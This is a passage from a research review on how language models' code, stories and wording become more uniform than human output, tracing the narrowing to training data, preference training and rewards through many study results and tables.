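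The human score of 14 is not a count of algorithms either, since Lee and colleagues found two or three per problem. Some of the score probably reflects style. Contest programmers often start from personal templates with their own abbreviations, and a measure that ranks pairs correctly 73% of the time may be affected by these. Jangra and Muresan do not explain how they chose the 26 or so human programs from a median of 185 per problem. While building the benchmark, they searched for dissimilar programs. If the comparison set came from that search, it exaggerates human variety.

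Another of their tests depends less on style. The benchmark includes two human programs for each problem, and a language model labelled programs by general approach, such as greedy (taking the best immediate step) or dynamic programming (building on stored answers to smaller problems). The researchers looked at problems where the two human programs took different approaches. Ten solutions by Gemma-4-31b included both approaches 28% of the time, while ten other human solutions did so 70% of the time. The test favours people because both target approaches come from human programs, but probably not by enough to produce a gap this wide.

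### Why 24 models added less than a better prompt

With set sizes matched to the human ones, the pooled programs of all 24 models scored 6.69, about half the human score, which suggests that different models often use the same algorithms. The score for Gemma-4-31b alone rose from 4.14 to 8.83 when the prompt included its earlier programs and asked for a fundamentally different approach.

The models mostly favour the same approaches. Jangra and Muresan compared how common each of the two human approaches was among people with how often models used it, and found an average correlation of 0.695. If every model uses the popular approach in nine programs out of ten, so will their combined output. A prompt that rules out the approaches already used lowers that share directly.

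Lee and colleagues had similar results with three models. Merging the models' solutions to introductory CodeForces problems raised the effective number of algorithms from 1.72 for the best single model to 1.92, compared with 2.31 for people. On introductory AtCoder problems, merging hardly raised the number.

### How the prompt affects the choice

These comparisons mostly used one fixed prompt per problem, whereas real requests come with project names, comments and other context. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) tested whether such details change which algorithm a model uses. They gave models 11 tasks, each with several valid algorithms, and varied one cue in the prompt over 46,535 runs.

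Cues relevant to the task had large effects. The models used recursion, in which a function calls itself, in 89% of programs for listing the contents of a tree when asked for readable code, but in none when asked to save memory.

Changing other, irrelevant cues, such as team names and colour themes, shifted an algorithm's share by an average of 26 percentage points across five commercial models, although the median shift was zero. The average probably overstates the effect, because it uses the largest difference between any two cues and each cue had only five runs. Even a model that ignored the cues and picked one of two algorithms at random would show an average gap of about 64 points between the highest and lowest shares across nine cues. At a temperature of zero, the models varied much less than that, but 16.5% of repeated prompts still produced more than one algorithm.

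Adding irrelevant text to the prompt made programs more alike on one task, a result that is harder to attribute to chance. The task was about Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The same memory-saving loop appeared in 35% of programs when the prompt contained no identifier, and in 68% to 84% when various meaningless identifiers were added.

Programs in everyday use may therefore vary more than fixed-prompt tests suggest, since programmers supply different contexts, but this variety is not necessarily the result of a well-reasoned choice by the user or the model. Naming an algorithm was more reliable. In 120 runs, 118 programs used the requested algorithm and all 120 passed their tests. Solutions to contest problems seem harder to steer. When Jangra and Muresan specified an approach that a model did not usually take, the share of solutions using it rose only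 from 15% to 35%.

### Training for correct programs

Reinforcement learning for code usually rewards each program that passes its tests, so a copy of a successful program gets the same reward as a new solution. Le Bronnec and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in this way on three sets of problems. Structural diversity, measured as 1 minus the average JPlag similarity, fell in 57.2% of 2,745 before-and-after comparisons and rose in 36.1%.

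Diversity fell by an average of only 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the figures include programs that failed. Training made more programs correct, so part of the fall may be due to less variety in the mistakes. The researchers report diversity among correct programs for the trained models but not for the original models, so it is unclear whether the range of working solutions shrank.

A different reward had the opposite effect, raising structural diversity in 66.9% of comparisons. It gave a program credit only if the whole set of attempts would have failed without that program, so duplicates earned nothing. Adding a direct reward for low JPlag similarity to the reward for correctness raised structural diversity in 77.4% of comparisons. With this combined reward, Qwen3-8B solved 98.5% of a set of beginners' tasks within ten attempts, compared with 88.0% after training for correctness alone.

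The effective number of groups among its correct programs also rose, from 17 to 81. Beginners' tasks are unlikely to have 81 different algorithms each, so the model was probably writing a few algorithms in many unusual structures. The reward helped the model solve more problems, but these figures do not measure how many new algorithms it found.

### Programs that fail together

Similar programs are a problem when one has to back up another. Some safety-critical systems run two separately written programs and fail only if both fail on the same input. If each program fails on 1 input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on 1 in 100 million. If they always fail on the same inputs, the system still fails on 1 in 10,000.

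Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, measured how much pairing programs improves reliability on three small contest problems. They paired programs written by 14 models, and also paired human programs written before language models were common.

| Problem | Average failure rate of one program | Improvement, two human programs | Improvement, two model programs | Improvement if independent |
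|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | 1 in 10,000 | 168 | 3,345 | 10,000 |
| Factovisors | 1 in 100,000 | 212 | 119 | 100,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | 1 in 100,000 | 2,093 | 1,206 | 100,000 |

Model programs fail together much more often than independent programs would, but so do human programs, and neither group is consistently worse. Pairing one human program with one model program gave larger improvements, of 6,342 and 407, on the first two problems. The exact numbers can depend heavily on a few remaining faults, because Almeida and colleagues reached these low failure rates by removing the least reliable programs. Their pools also mixed models, temperatures and four programming languages, so programs from a single model and prompt might share more failures.

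Factors and Factorials is an example of a shared failure. On 98 of its 99 test inputs, more than a fifth of the commercial models' programs gave a wrong answer. The same was true of human programs on only four inputs. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the models missed a requirement such as the exact layout of the output. A second program based on the same misreading of the instructions offers no protection against the error, even if its algorithm is different.

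### Whether programs should differ

Convergence can be desirable. A developer who needs to sort a list wants a standard, well-tested method, and colleagues can maintain familiar code more easily. Lee and colleagues inspected the introductory problems and found that human solutions converge too, with most using the same algorithm. None of the comparisons with people shows that the models' usual choices are worse than the human alternatives.

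Convergence is harder to justify when the best algorithm depends on the purpose. A simple loop finds the nth Fibonacci number in about n steps. A method that multiplies matrices needs only about log n steps, but it is easier to get wrong. When Narula and colleagues told models to act as a computer science professor, 43% of the programs used matrices and 80% of all programs passed. When the role was a junior developer, every program used the loop and passed. The loop is sensible for small numbers, and the matrix method may be worth using for very large ones. The approach a model uses most often also tends to be the one most popular among people, which need not be the best for a particular user.

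Like most of the story comparisons, DivAlgo compares one model with many people, so it does not show that a model is less inventive than a single programmer. The pool of 24 models is more comparable to a group of people, but it still reached only about half the human score.

Working with a model also seems to make programmers' own solutions more alike on some tasks. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compared programmers who worked with and without a model's help. On algorithmic tasks, where a standard answer is easiest to defend, the average distance between solutions was 44.9% lower with help. On open-ended design tasks, solutions were as varied with help as without it.

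## Tracing repeated content back to the training text

Comparisons with human writing show that models repeat themselves, but not where the repeated material comes from. Researchers have therefore compared models' output with the text the models were trained on. If the repetition simply reflected that text, the words, opinions and plots that a model repeats would be common there too.

### Reviews, programs and climate solutions

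Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They use "generative monoculture" to mean that some attribute, such as sentiment, varies less in a model's output than in the human text it learned from. They took 742 books from Goodreads, with ten reviews each, and asked several models for ten reviews of every book. They then used a classifier to label each review as negative (0) or positive (1), and averaged the labels for each book.

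| Source of the reviews | Books with an average sentiment above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% |
| Llama-2, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna (Llama-2 after supervised fine-tuning) | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat (Llama-2 after training on human preferences) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model's reviews were almost as mixed as the readers', so the uniform praise came mostly from later training. Asking Llama-2-chat to write as one of ten named people only lowered its figure to 58.1%. The finished model's reviews also covered fewer topics per book.

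The programming results are less worrying. On 100 easy contest problems, correct programs by GPT-4 used a narrower range of algorithms than 20 correct human programs did. But the models' programs were more than twice as likely as the human ones to be correct, and they ran faster. Training that removes slow and faulty programs should narrow the range somewhat.

The main weakness of the study is that Wu and colleagues could not see the training data. They chose popular datasets that the models had probably learned from, but a model trained on Goodreads would also have been trained on publishers' blurbs and newspaper reviews, which may be more positive. The low figure for base Llama-2 makes it less likely that these other sources explain the results for the Llama models, but there is no such check for GPT-4.

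In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) extended the idea to topics and used base models as the comparison set. Their study therefore measures what post-training changes, not how far a base model departs from its corpus. They asked models from eight families 64 versions of a question about the best solution to climate change, 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics.

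The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the large post-trained models as for the smaller base models. If 10% of the smaller models' answers mentioned it, for example, 83% of the larger models' answers would. Alternative economic systems and social or political approaches became rarer. On poverty and homelessness, post-training shifted answers towards universal basic income and retraining workers, and away from reforms of pensions or renting.

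The narrowing favours different topics in different models. Post-training made nuclear energy less common in the eight families, while fast models from leading developers mentioned it much more often. Part of the loss may also come from answer length, since the prompts asked for a single sentence and the post-trained models gave shorter answers, with room for fewer topics.

### Elias and the lighthouse

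Hamilton and Mimno collected stories from four models, including the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose training data they could search. The others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-Mini. Each model wrote 1,000 stories for each of five plain requests, such as "Write a story". Another model picked out the names, settings and professions in the 20,000 stories. A statistical procedure then selected 11 words that covered most of the stories: Elias, Mara, Elara, keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian, conductor and lighthouse.

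At least one core word appears in 88.3% of the stories and a lighthouse in 51.2%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". All four models often write about lighthouses, but the names depend more on the model. Gemini tends to use Elias, GPT tends to use Mara and Olmo tends to use Elara.

The researchers compared the frequency of these words with their frequency in 2,700 contemporary novels and in Olmo 3's training data. They used a classifier to separate fiction from other text. The table gives occurrences per million words.

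| Word | Models' stories | Contemporary novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The name Elias is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in the novels. Amateur fiction does not explain the difference either. A lighthouse appears in 0.09% of 272,600 human stories from Reddit.

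The first column of the table combines four models, but the training data belongs only to Olmo 3. Comparing Olmo's own stories with its post-training fiction is fairer, and the gaps remain large. Elias appeared 17 times as often in Olmo's stories as in that fiction, Elara 61 times as often, and "lighthouse" 194 times as often. So the frequency of these words in the training text cannot by itself explain how often the model uses them.

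Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data include a core word. The share rises from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the RL data. This rise is weak evidence that preference training promotes such stories. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answers in the DPO data. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, DPO would not have directly trained the model to favour them. The published RL data also may not include the answers that the model wrote during training.

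The name Elara hardly occurs in novels or pretraining text but is fairly common in the post-training stories. Karouzos and colleagues reported that other models wrote the SFT answers for Olmo 3's reasoning version, so Olmo may well have learned the name from those answers. This would explain how the name spreads between models, but not how models first came to use it.

### How a rare story could become the usual one

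Sharpening a distribution can make 3.8% of the post-training stories determine what a model usually writes, if the other stories are varied enough. Suppose that one stock story has a 4% chance of following a prompt, and 960 other stories have a 0.1% chance each. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the stock story's share to 62.5%, and cubing them raises it to 98.5%. The stock story's share grows because it starts out more likely than any single alternative, even though it is rare overall.

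The relevant frequency may also differ from the one in the table. Three quarters of the post-training stories come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or from datasets derived from it. Many are fan fiction about characters from cartoons and video games. A user who asks for a story about a particular character gets that character rather than Elias. The best comparison would be with answers to open-ended requests, where core words may be much more common. Hamilton and Mimno did not separate these requests. They say that more complex prompts gave similar results, but report no figures.

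Word frequencies in the corpus still matter. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compared the vocabulary of pretraining corpora with that of benchmark tests. When the researchers selected training documents whose vocabulary was closer to that of one test, accuracy rose mainly on that test. The tests measured how well a model predicts given answers, not what it writes when free to choose. A model could easily learn how rare the name Elias is in general and still choose it every time it names a story's hero.

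Much of the post-training fiction contains copyrighted characters, crude humour or adult content, which developers usually train models to avoid. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that a harmless tale about a lighthouse keeper may be what remains, but leave the question to future work. This would explain why the fan fiction disappears, but not why lighthouses replace it when there are so many other harmless settings. The researchers also did not retrain the model without the 3,053 stories, so it is unknown whether those stories cause the repetition at all.

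### Sentence structures and phrases from existing text

A model may also reuse patterns that a search for single words would miss. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and looked for sequences that recurred across many texts. They call a frequently repeated sequence a template. The phrases "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" have the same sequence of articles, adjectives, nouns and prepositions.

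In summaries of film reviews, about 95% of the models' texts contained a six-word template, compared with 46% of the human summaries. Much of this gap disappears after adjusting for length. OLMo-7B (an older relative of Olmo 3) and GPT-4o each used 0.041 templates per word, almost the same as people's 0.040, although Llama-3-70B used 0.151. The difference was clearer in news summaries, where every model used at least about twice as many templates per word as people did. In medical reviews, which follow a set form, most models used fewer than people did.

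Shaib and colleagues then looked for OLMo's templates among the 50,000 most common six-word structures in a sample of its pretraining data. They found 75% of the templates there, compared with 34% of other sequences chosen at random. The templates were also easier for OLMo to predict than other sequences at the earliest saved point in its training, after only 4 billion tokens. Most of these structures therefore did not come from fine-tuning.

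However, the 34% figure is a poor baseline. Templates are by definition common sequences, so they are more likely than random ones to be common in any English text. A better baseline would be the templates that people repeat in their own summaries. If 75% of those also appeared in the sample, there would be little reason to think the overlap is specific to models.

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, searched for reused wording. Their Creativity Index is higher when less of a text could be assembled from phrases already on the web. For a given length L, they compute the share of words that are not part of any run of L or more words found in a reference collection. The index is the sum of these shares over a range of lengths. For example, if the only run of five or more words that a ten-word sentence shares with the collection is five words long, the share is 0.5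 for L = 5 and 1 for L = 6.

The reference collection was RedPajama, which has 900 million web documents. The human texts scored 52.2% higher than the models' in fiction, 31.1% higher in poetry and 115.3% higher in speeches. The human texts came from published books, popular modern poems and famous speeches, so the comparison is with accomplished writers. Matches from about 13 web documents covered half the words of a model's text, compared with 41 documents for a human text.

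The index has biases. Classic novels scored 13.8% higher than books published in 2023, which Lu and colleagues tentatively attribute to richer themes, techniques and language. Old-fashioned wording is also rarer on the modern web, which alone would raise the score. Scores can differ as much between human books as between models. *The Hunger Games*, for example, scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*.

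### Why two studies disagree about post-training

Lu and colleagues compared three models before and after training on human preferences. The index fell by 30.1% on average when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when close paraphrases counted too. The loss was therefore greater in wording than in content, perhaps because the models had learned phrases that raters like.

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, reached the opposite verdict. They define originality as the share of word sequences that do not occur in the model's own training data, and combine it with a quality rating from GPT-4o. The combined novelty score is the harmonic mean of originality o and quality q:

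novelty = 2oq / (o + q)

This average stays low if either part is low. A text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.2 scores 0.33, while one with 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.62. The researchers applied this average to 250 prompts for each of three tasks, comparing the base version of OLMo-7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The table uses five-word sequences and lists the base version's score first.

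| Task | Originality | Quality | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a children's story | 0.37 → 0.42 | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| Writing a line of poetry | 0.41 → 0.71 | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.26 → 0.59 |
| Solving a problem with household objects | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.56 |

A definition that includes quality will usually favour post-trained models, because they follow instructions better. This explains part of the difference in verdicts that Thennal and Hatzel pointed out, but not all of it, because originality rose even without the quality rating. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the reference text, since they searched the model's own training data while Lu and colleagues searched a general collection of web text. A phrase that is common on the web but missing from the model's training data would count as original in the Padmakumar study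 and as reused in the Lu study.

The tasks also differ. Lu and colleagues asked for several paragraphs that continued a human opening, while most of the other study's gain in originality came from single lines of poetry. The base model also received five examples before each task and may have reused their phrasing. The gain comes from one pair of models, so it is not strong evidence against a fall found in three pairs. A fair test would apply both definitions to the same texts.

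In the second study, the instruction-trained model scored higher than the reference texts on stories and poetry, but GPT models had written the reference stories, so only the poetry result shows a model outscoring human writing. On the household problems, the model did worse than the references.

### New word sequences and creativity

Both measures assume that an unseen word sequence is a sign of originality. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, tested this assumption with 26 professional writers, who read short passages closely. Half of the passages in the main study came from fiction in the *New Yorker*, and two OLMo models wrote the rest. An expression counted as creative only if the writers judged that it made sense, fitted its context and seemed novel.

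Expressions with rarer word sequences were more likely to be judged creative, and an increase of one standard deviation in rarity roughly doubled the odds. But the rarest quarter of expressions were still judged not creative about 91% of the time, and a quarter of the creative expressions had more ordinary wording than average. One writer praised "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", a line made of common word sequences. Another criticised OLMo-2's "each word spoken a thread in the slow weaving of trust", which is new but mixes its metaphors.

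The 91% figure partly reflects how rare creative expressions are overall. The writers marked only 7% of all expressions as novel, compared with about 9% of the rarest, so rarity is a real but weak signal of novelty. It is less reliable for the two OLMo models, whose rarer expressions were less likely to fit their context, a pattern not found in human writing. A rise in unseen word sequences after training could therefore mean more invention or more awkward phrasing.

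Since a model can be original and still repeat itself, the dispute over post-training and originality does not settle whether post-training causes homogenisation.

### From a match to a cause

A model could have learned a word it repeats from the training data if the word appears there, but if the word is rarer there than in the model's output, copying frequencies cannot fully explain the repetition. Neither finding identifies which step in training led the model to overuse the word. Two investigations also examined what training rewards.

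Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts written before chatbots were common. The word "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. The post-trained version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of those were also more frequent than in the human abstracts.

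Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer the words that models overuse. They recruited raters mainly from African countries where English is widely used, because companies often recruit raters in the Global South. The raters saw pairs of machine-written abstracts on the same subject, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They preferred the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 usable judgments. This preference is small, though training can amplify small preferences, and the two abstracts could have differed in other ways. The result does not fit typicality bias well, since the base model seldom used "nuanced". Juzek and Ward did not train a model on their raters' choices, so it remains an inference that such preferences lead models to overuse these words.

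A developer can inspect the rewards used in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT began to mention goblins in its metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward used to train this personality tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same task. As the habit grew in training, it also spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI later found many examples of the habit in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes how a model's own answers can carry a habit into the next round of training.

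This case shows how a reward can make a model favour a word even if it is not common in human writing. It is stronger evidence than a word count, but the causal test is incomplete. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data when GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it has not reported results from a model trained after the change. Mentions of goblins fell earlier, after OpenAI withdrew the personality, but that changed the prompts ChatGPT received and not what the model had learned.

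Researchers could settle the question by changing the data and training again, as in later experiments that insert chosen metaphors into fine-tuning text. For the lighthouse stories, they could remove the 918 core-word stories from Olmo 3's DPO and RL data and repeat its preference training. The data is public, and these stages are small compared with pretraining. If Olmo still wrote about lighthouses, the cause would have to be the earlier training or the rewards.

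## Diversity before and after each training stage

Researchers can investigate more directly when a model began to favour certain words by sampling from its checkpoints, which are versions saved between training stages. Matching a story's words to a corpus does not show this. Olmo 3 has public checkpoints that all share the same pretraining, so any difference between them must come from later training or from how researchers prompted them.

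Comparing diversity before and after each training stage shows where a loss occurs but doesn't fully explain it. Each stage combines a training method, a set of examples and the model the previous stage produced, and any of these could have caused the loss.

### How post-training came under suspicion

The view that post-training causes homogenisation goes back to studies that compared models before and after it. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward that predicts human preferences. According to *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), the experiment used models with 7 billion parameters, trained to summarise text. RL made the summaries less varied in both wording and meaning. Karouzos and colleagues add that variety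 fell both among repeated summaries of one text and across summaries of different texts.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) linked the narrowing of output to instruction tuning and to training on rewards. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that base models did better on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing, according to *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

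These studies agree that some training stage after pretraining reduces variety, but they agree less about which one. Karouzos and colleagues note that researchers have blamed SFT in work on reasoning, DPO in work on stories, and the reward step in work on creative tasks. Those studies also used different models and training data.

### Two routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Two training routes start from the base model, one leading to a version that reasons before answering and the other to a version that answers directly. Both routes go through SFT, DPO and RL, and the researchers tested the model after each stage. The remaining six checkpoints went straight from the base model to RL, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a general mixture of tasks.

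The researchers gave every checkpoint the same 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, stories and questions about contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each checkpoint answered each prompt 16 times. The table shows how the mean embedding distance between those answers changed, as a percentage of its value in the base model. They removed the reasoning text before measuring, so the figures cover only the final answers.

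| Route and task | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning version, all tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Direct version, all tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL only, all tasks | – | – | −7 | 93 |
| Reasoning version, stories | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 |
| Direct version, stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| RL only, stories | – | – | 0 | 100 |

On average, the reasoning version's loss of diversity happened almost entirely at SFT, while the direct version lost a large further share at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the data. Just two models wrote the SFT answers for the reasoning version, whereas those for the direct version came from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

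The direct version's 38% loss is measured against the base model, but its SFT started from the reasoning version after SFT, which had already lost 62%. The second round of SFT therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%. This supports the explanation from data more strongly than the table suggests, since training on answers from more sources apparently restored some of the variety. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of using more sources, because the new data also dropped the reasoning and added other kinds of task.

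For stories, diversity recovered much less, from 44% of the base level to 51%. Both routes lost most of their diversity before DPO and finished at the same level, so the contrast between them hardly applies to creative writing.

The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories, was 6.9 for the base model's 16 stories per prompt and about 2.6 for those of both finished versions, even though the finished versions' wording was more varied. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred the finished versions' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Most of that improvement came at SFT, the stage that also made the stories more alike. After SFT alone, the reasoning version already won 96.8% of comparisons and the direct version 93.1%.

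The checkpoints trained only with RL kept 93% of the base model's diversity. Their stories won only about half of the comparisons with the base model's, so training had barely changed them. None of the rewards concerned creative writing. The result shows that rewards for mathematics and code have little effect on stories, but it is weak evidence of how a reward for good stories would affect diversity.

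Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning step itself makes answers more alike. They suppressed it in the reasoning version and report that diversity did not recover. This is roughly true of stories, where the mean distance rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the base model. But in their detailed results for summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, with their win rate against the reference summaries falling from 38.2% to 12.5%, so the added variety may have been of little use.

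An experiment on values supports the idea that the data matter at least as much as the method. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models always to favour the same side in everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. Whether trained with SFT, DPO or RL, the models came to take that side on new questions too, including questions about areas of life that the training had left out. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to. The experiment shows that any of the three methods can narrow a model when all the examples favour the same side, though the result may not carry over to fiction because the training used multiple-choice questions.

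### Lost errors and lost answers

Part of this loss is only a loss of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also compared correct answers alone on tasks with checkable answers. On one such task, a set of school mathematics problems, the distance between all outputs fell by 0.121 from the base model to the reasoning version (from 0.172 to 0.051). The distance between correct outputs fell by 0.085 (from 0.135 to 0.050), about 70% of the overall drop. Correct solutions to a problem share the same final answer, so this loss is in the variety of ways the model reaches or explains it.

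In the paper's summary, the share of the drop that remains is 57% to 64% for mathematics and 83% for prompts with checkable instructions, such as a required format. It is lower for programs, at 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and under 10% on HumanEval, another set. The MBPP figure seems inconsistent with the detailed results, where the reasoning version's drop was 0.202 for all programs and 0.132 for correct ones, which gives 65%. The detailed figures are themselves approximate, because the base model's correct answers come from the problems it could solve, which are probably the easier ones.

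For code, the researchers also compared structure. They parsed each correct program into a tree showing how its parts fit together, then measured how much the small branches of two programs' trees differed. A score of 0 means the programs have the same branches, and 1 means they share none.

| Correct programs | Base model | Reasoning version | Direct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
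| HumanEval | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Working programs became clearly more alike on MBPP, but their similarity hardly changed on HumanEval. The study's main text compares 0.53 for the reasoning version with 0.89 for a model trained only with RL, which is misleading because the first number comes from HumanEval and the second from MBPP. The base model's HumanEval score is also uncertain because the model solved only 14% of those problems in 16 attempts, leaving few correct programs to compare.

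Losing variety also matters for tasks where every answer is right or wrong, because it weakens the method of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On the school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, because its errors were scattered while its correct answers agreed. The reasoning version gained only 0.4 percentage points, from about 93%, partly because it had less room to improve and partly because 16 nearly identical answers carry little more information than one.

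### Continuing other people's stories

For stories, Li and colleagues instead gave the model most of a human story to continue. They used four checkpoints of a larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, covering the base model and the three later stages of the direct version.

The openings came from 3,023 short stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, 230 stories written by recruited writers in workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. The researchers cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, and sampled five continuations from each checkpoint at each cut. They used the author's own ending as the human comparison.

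One of their measures is how evenly a story changes topic. They converted each sentence into an embedding, measured the distance from each embedding to the next, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean. The result is 0 if all the distances are equal, and about 0.09 if they alternate between 1.0 and 1.2. A writer who dwells on one subject for several sentences and then jumps to another gets a higher score than one who moves on at a steady pace.

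In the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's score was 8% below the human score. The gap grew to 15% after SFT and 22% after DPO, and stayed there after RL. The finished model's steps were more uniform than the human writers', though slightly longer on average.

The base model's 8% shortfall is evidence that prediction alone makes stories flatter only if it holds across prompts. The base model received only the opening, while the later checkpoints also received an instruction to continue the story in the same style. Li and colleagues reran the base model with that instruction added as plain text. The table shows the results, along with a second measure, the variance of writing style from story to story (human writing = 1). The scores come from matched subsets of the stories, so they differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

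| Measure and source | Human | Base, opening only | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven steps, *New Yorker* | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Uneven steps, workshops | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Uneven steps, StoryStar | 0.107 | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Style variance, *New Yorker* | 1.00 | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
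| Style variance, workshops | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Style variance, StoryStar | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

When given the instruction, the base model produced steps as uneven as the human writers' in all three sources. On this measure, there is little sign that pretraining flattens stories, and all of the flattening happens after it.

The style results are less clear. For the *New Yorker* stories, adding one instruction cut the base model's variance from three times the human level to 0.70 times, a larger change than all of post-training made after that. This fits Fortier and colleagues' report that prompting alone can make base models converge. For the two amateur sources, however, the instruction made almost no difference. The base model's high variance is also not necessarily a strength. Its continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged 12 sentences,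 against 56 in the originals, and some of the variance may come from text that was no longer a story.

The style variance also compares one model with many authors. To avoid this, Li and colleagues measured how far the five continuations of the same opening differed from one another in style. Relative to the base model, the variance was 0.83 after SFT, 0.37 after DPO and 0.43 after RL. DPO caused most of the loss here, whereas SFT caused most of it in the smaller model's stories. The studies may disagree because they measured different things. Li and colleagues used openings of a thousand words or more, which already fix the characters and much of the plot, and embeddings that represent style. The smaller model had to invent its stories from a short prompt, and the embeddings in that study represented meaning. SFT may reduce variety in what a model writes about, and DPO variety in how it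 writes, but nobody has measured both in the same stories.

An emotion classifier labelled 41% of the human sentences in the *New Yorker* endings as expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity. The figure was 79% for the base model, 37% after SFT and 21% for the finished model, so post-training reduced the share from above the human level to below it. The classifier matched the reference labels for only 66% of test sentences, but Li and colleagues calculate that its errors would shrink the gap between people and the finished model rather than create it.

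Perhaps the clearest sign of homogenisation in the study is that the source of the opening had little effect on the finished model's endings. The share of emotional sentences differed by 17.8 percentage points between the *New Yorker* and StoryStar in the human endings, but by at most 3.3 points across the three sources in the model's endings. The style of the endings also became almost indistinguishable across sources, although the prompt told the model to keep the original tone and voice.

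Comparisons of base and finished models from three other families, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, mostly gave the same result. Post-training made the steps more even and lowered the share of emotional sentences in all nine combinations of family and source. It did not always reduce the variety of styles, since Llama's style variance on the workshop stories rose from 0.75 to 1.35. The researchers did not ask readers whether the finished models' endings felt flatter, so it is unclear how much of this anyone would notice.

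### Counting only the good outputs

Shypula and colleagues object that variety has little practical value if the outputs are unusable. They propose counting the distinct outputs that are good enough and dividing by the number of attempts.

Suppose a base model writes 10 usable stories in 100 attempts, all with different plots. After preference training, it writes 90 usable stories, but they share only 30 plots. The trained model repeats plots far more often, yet 100 attempts now give a user three times as many different plots in usable stories.

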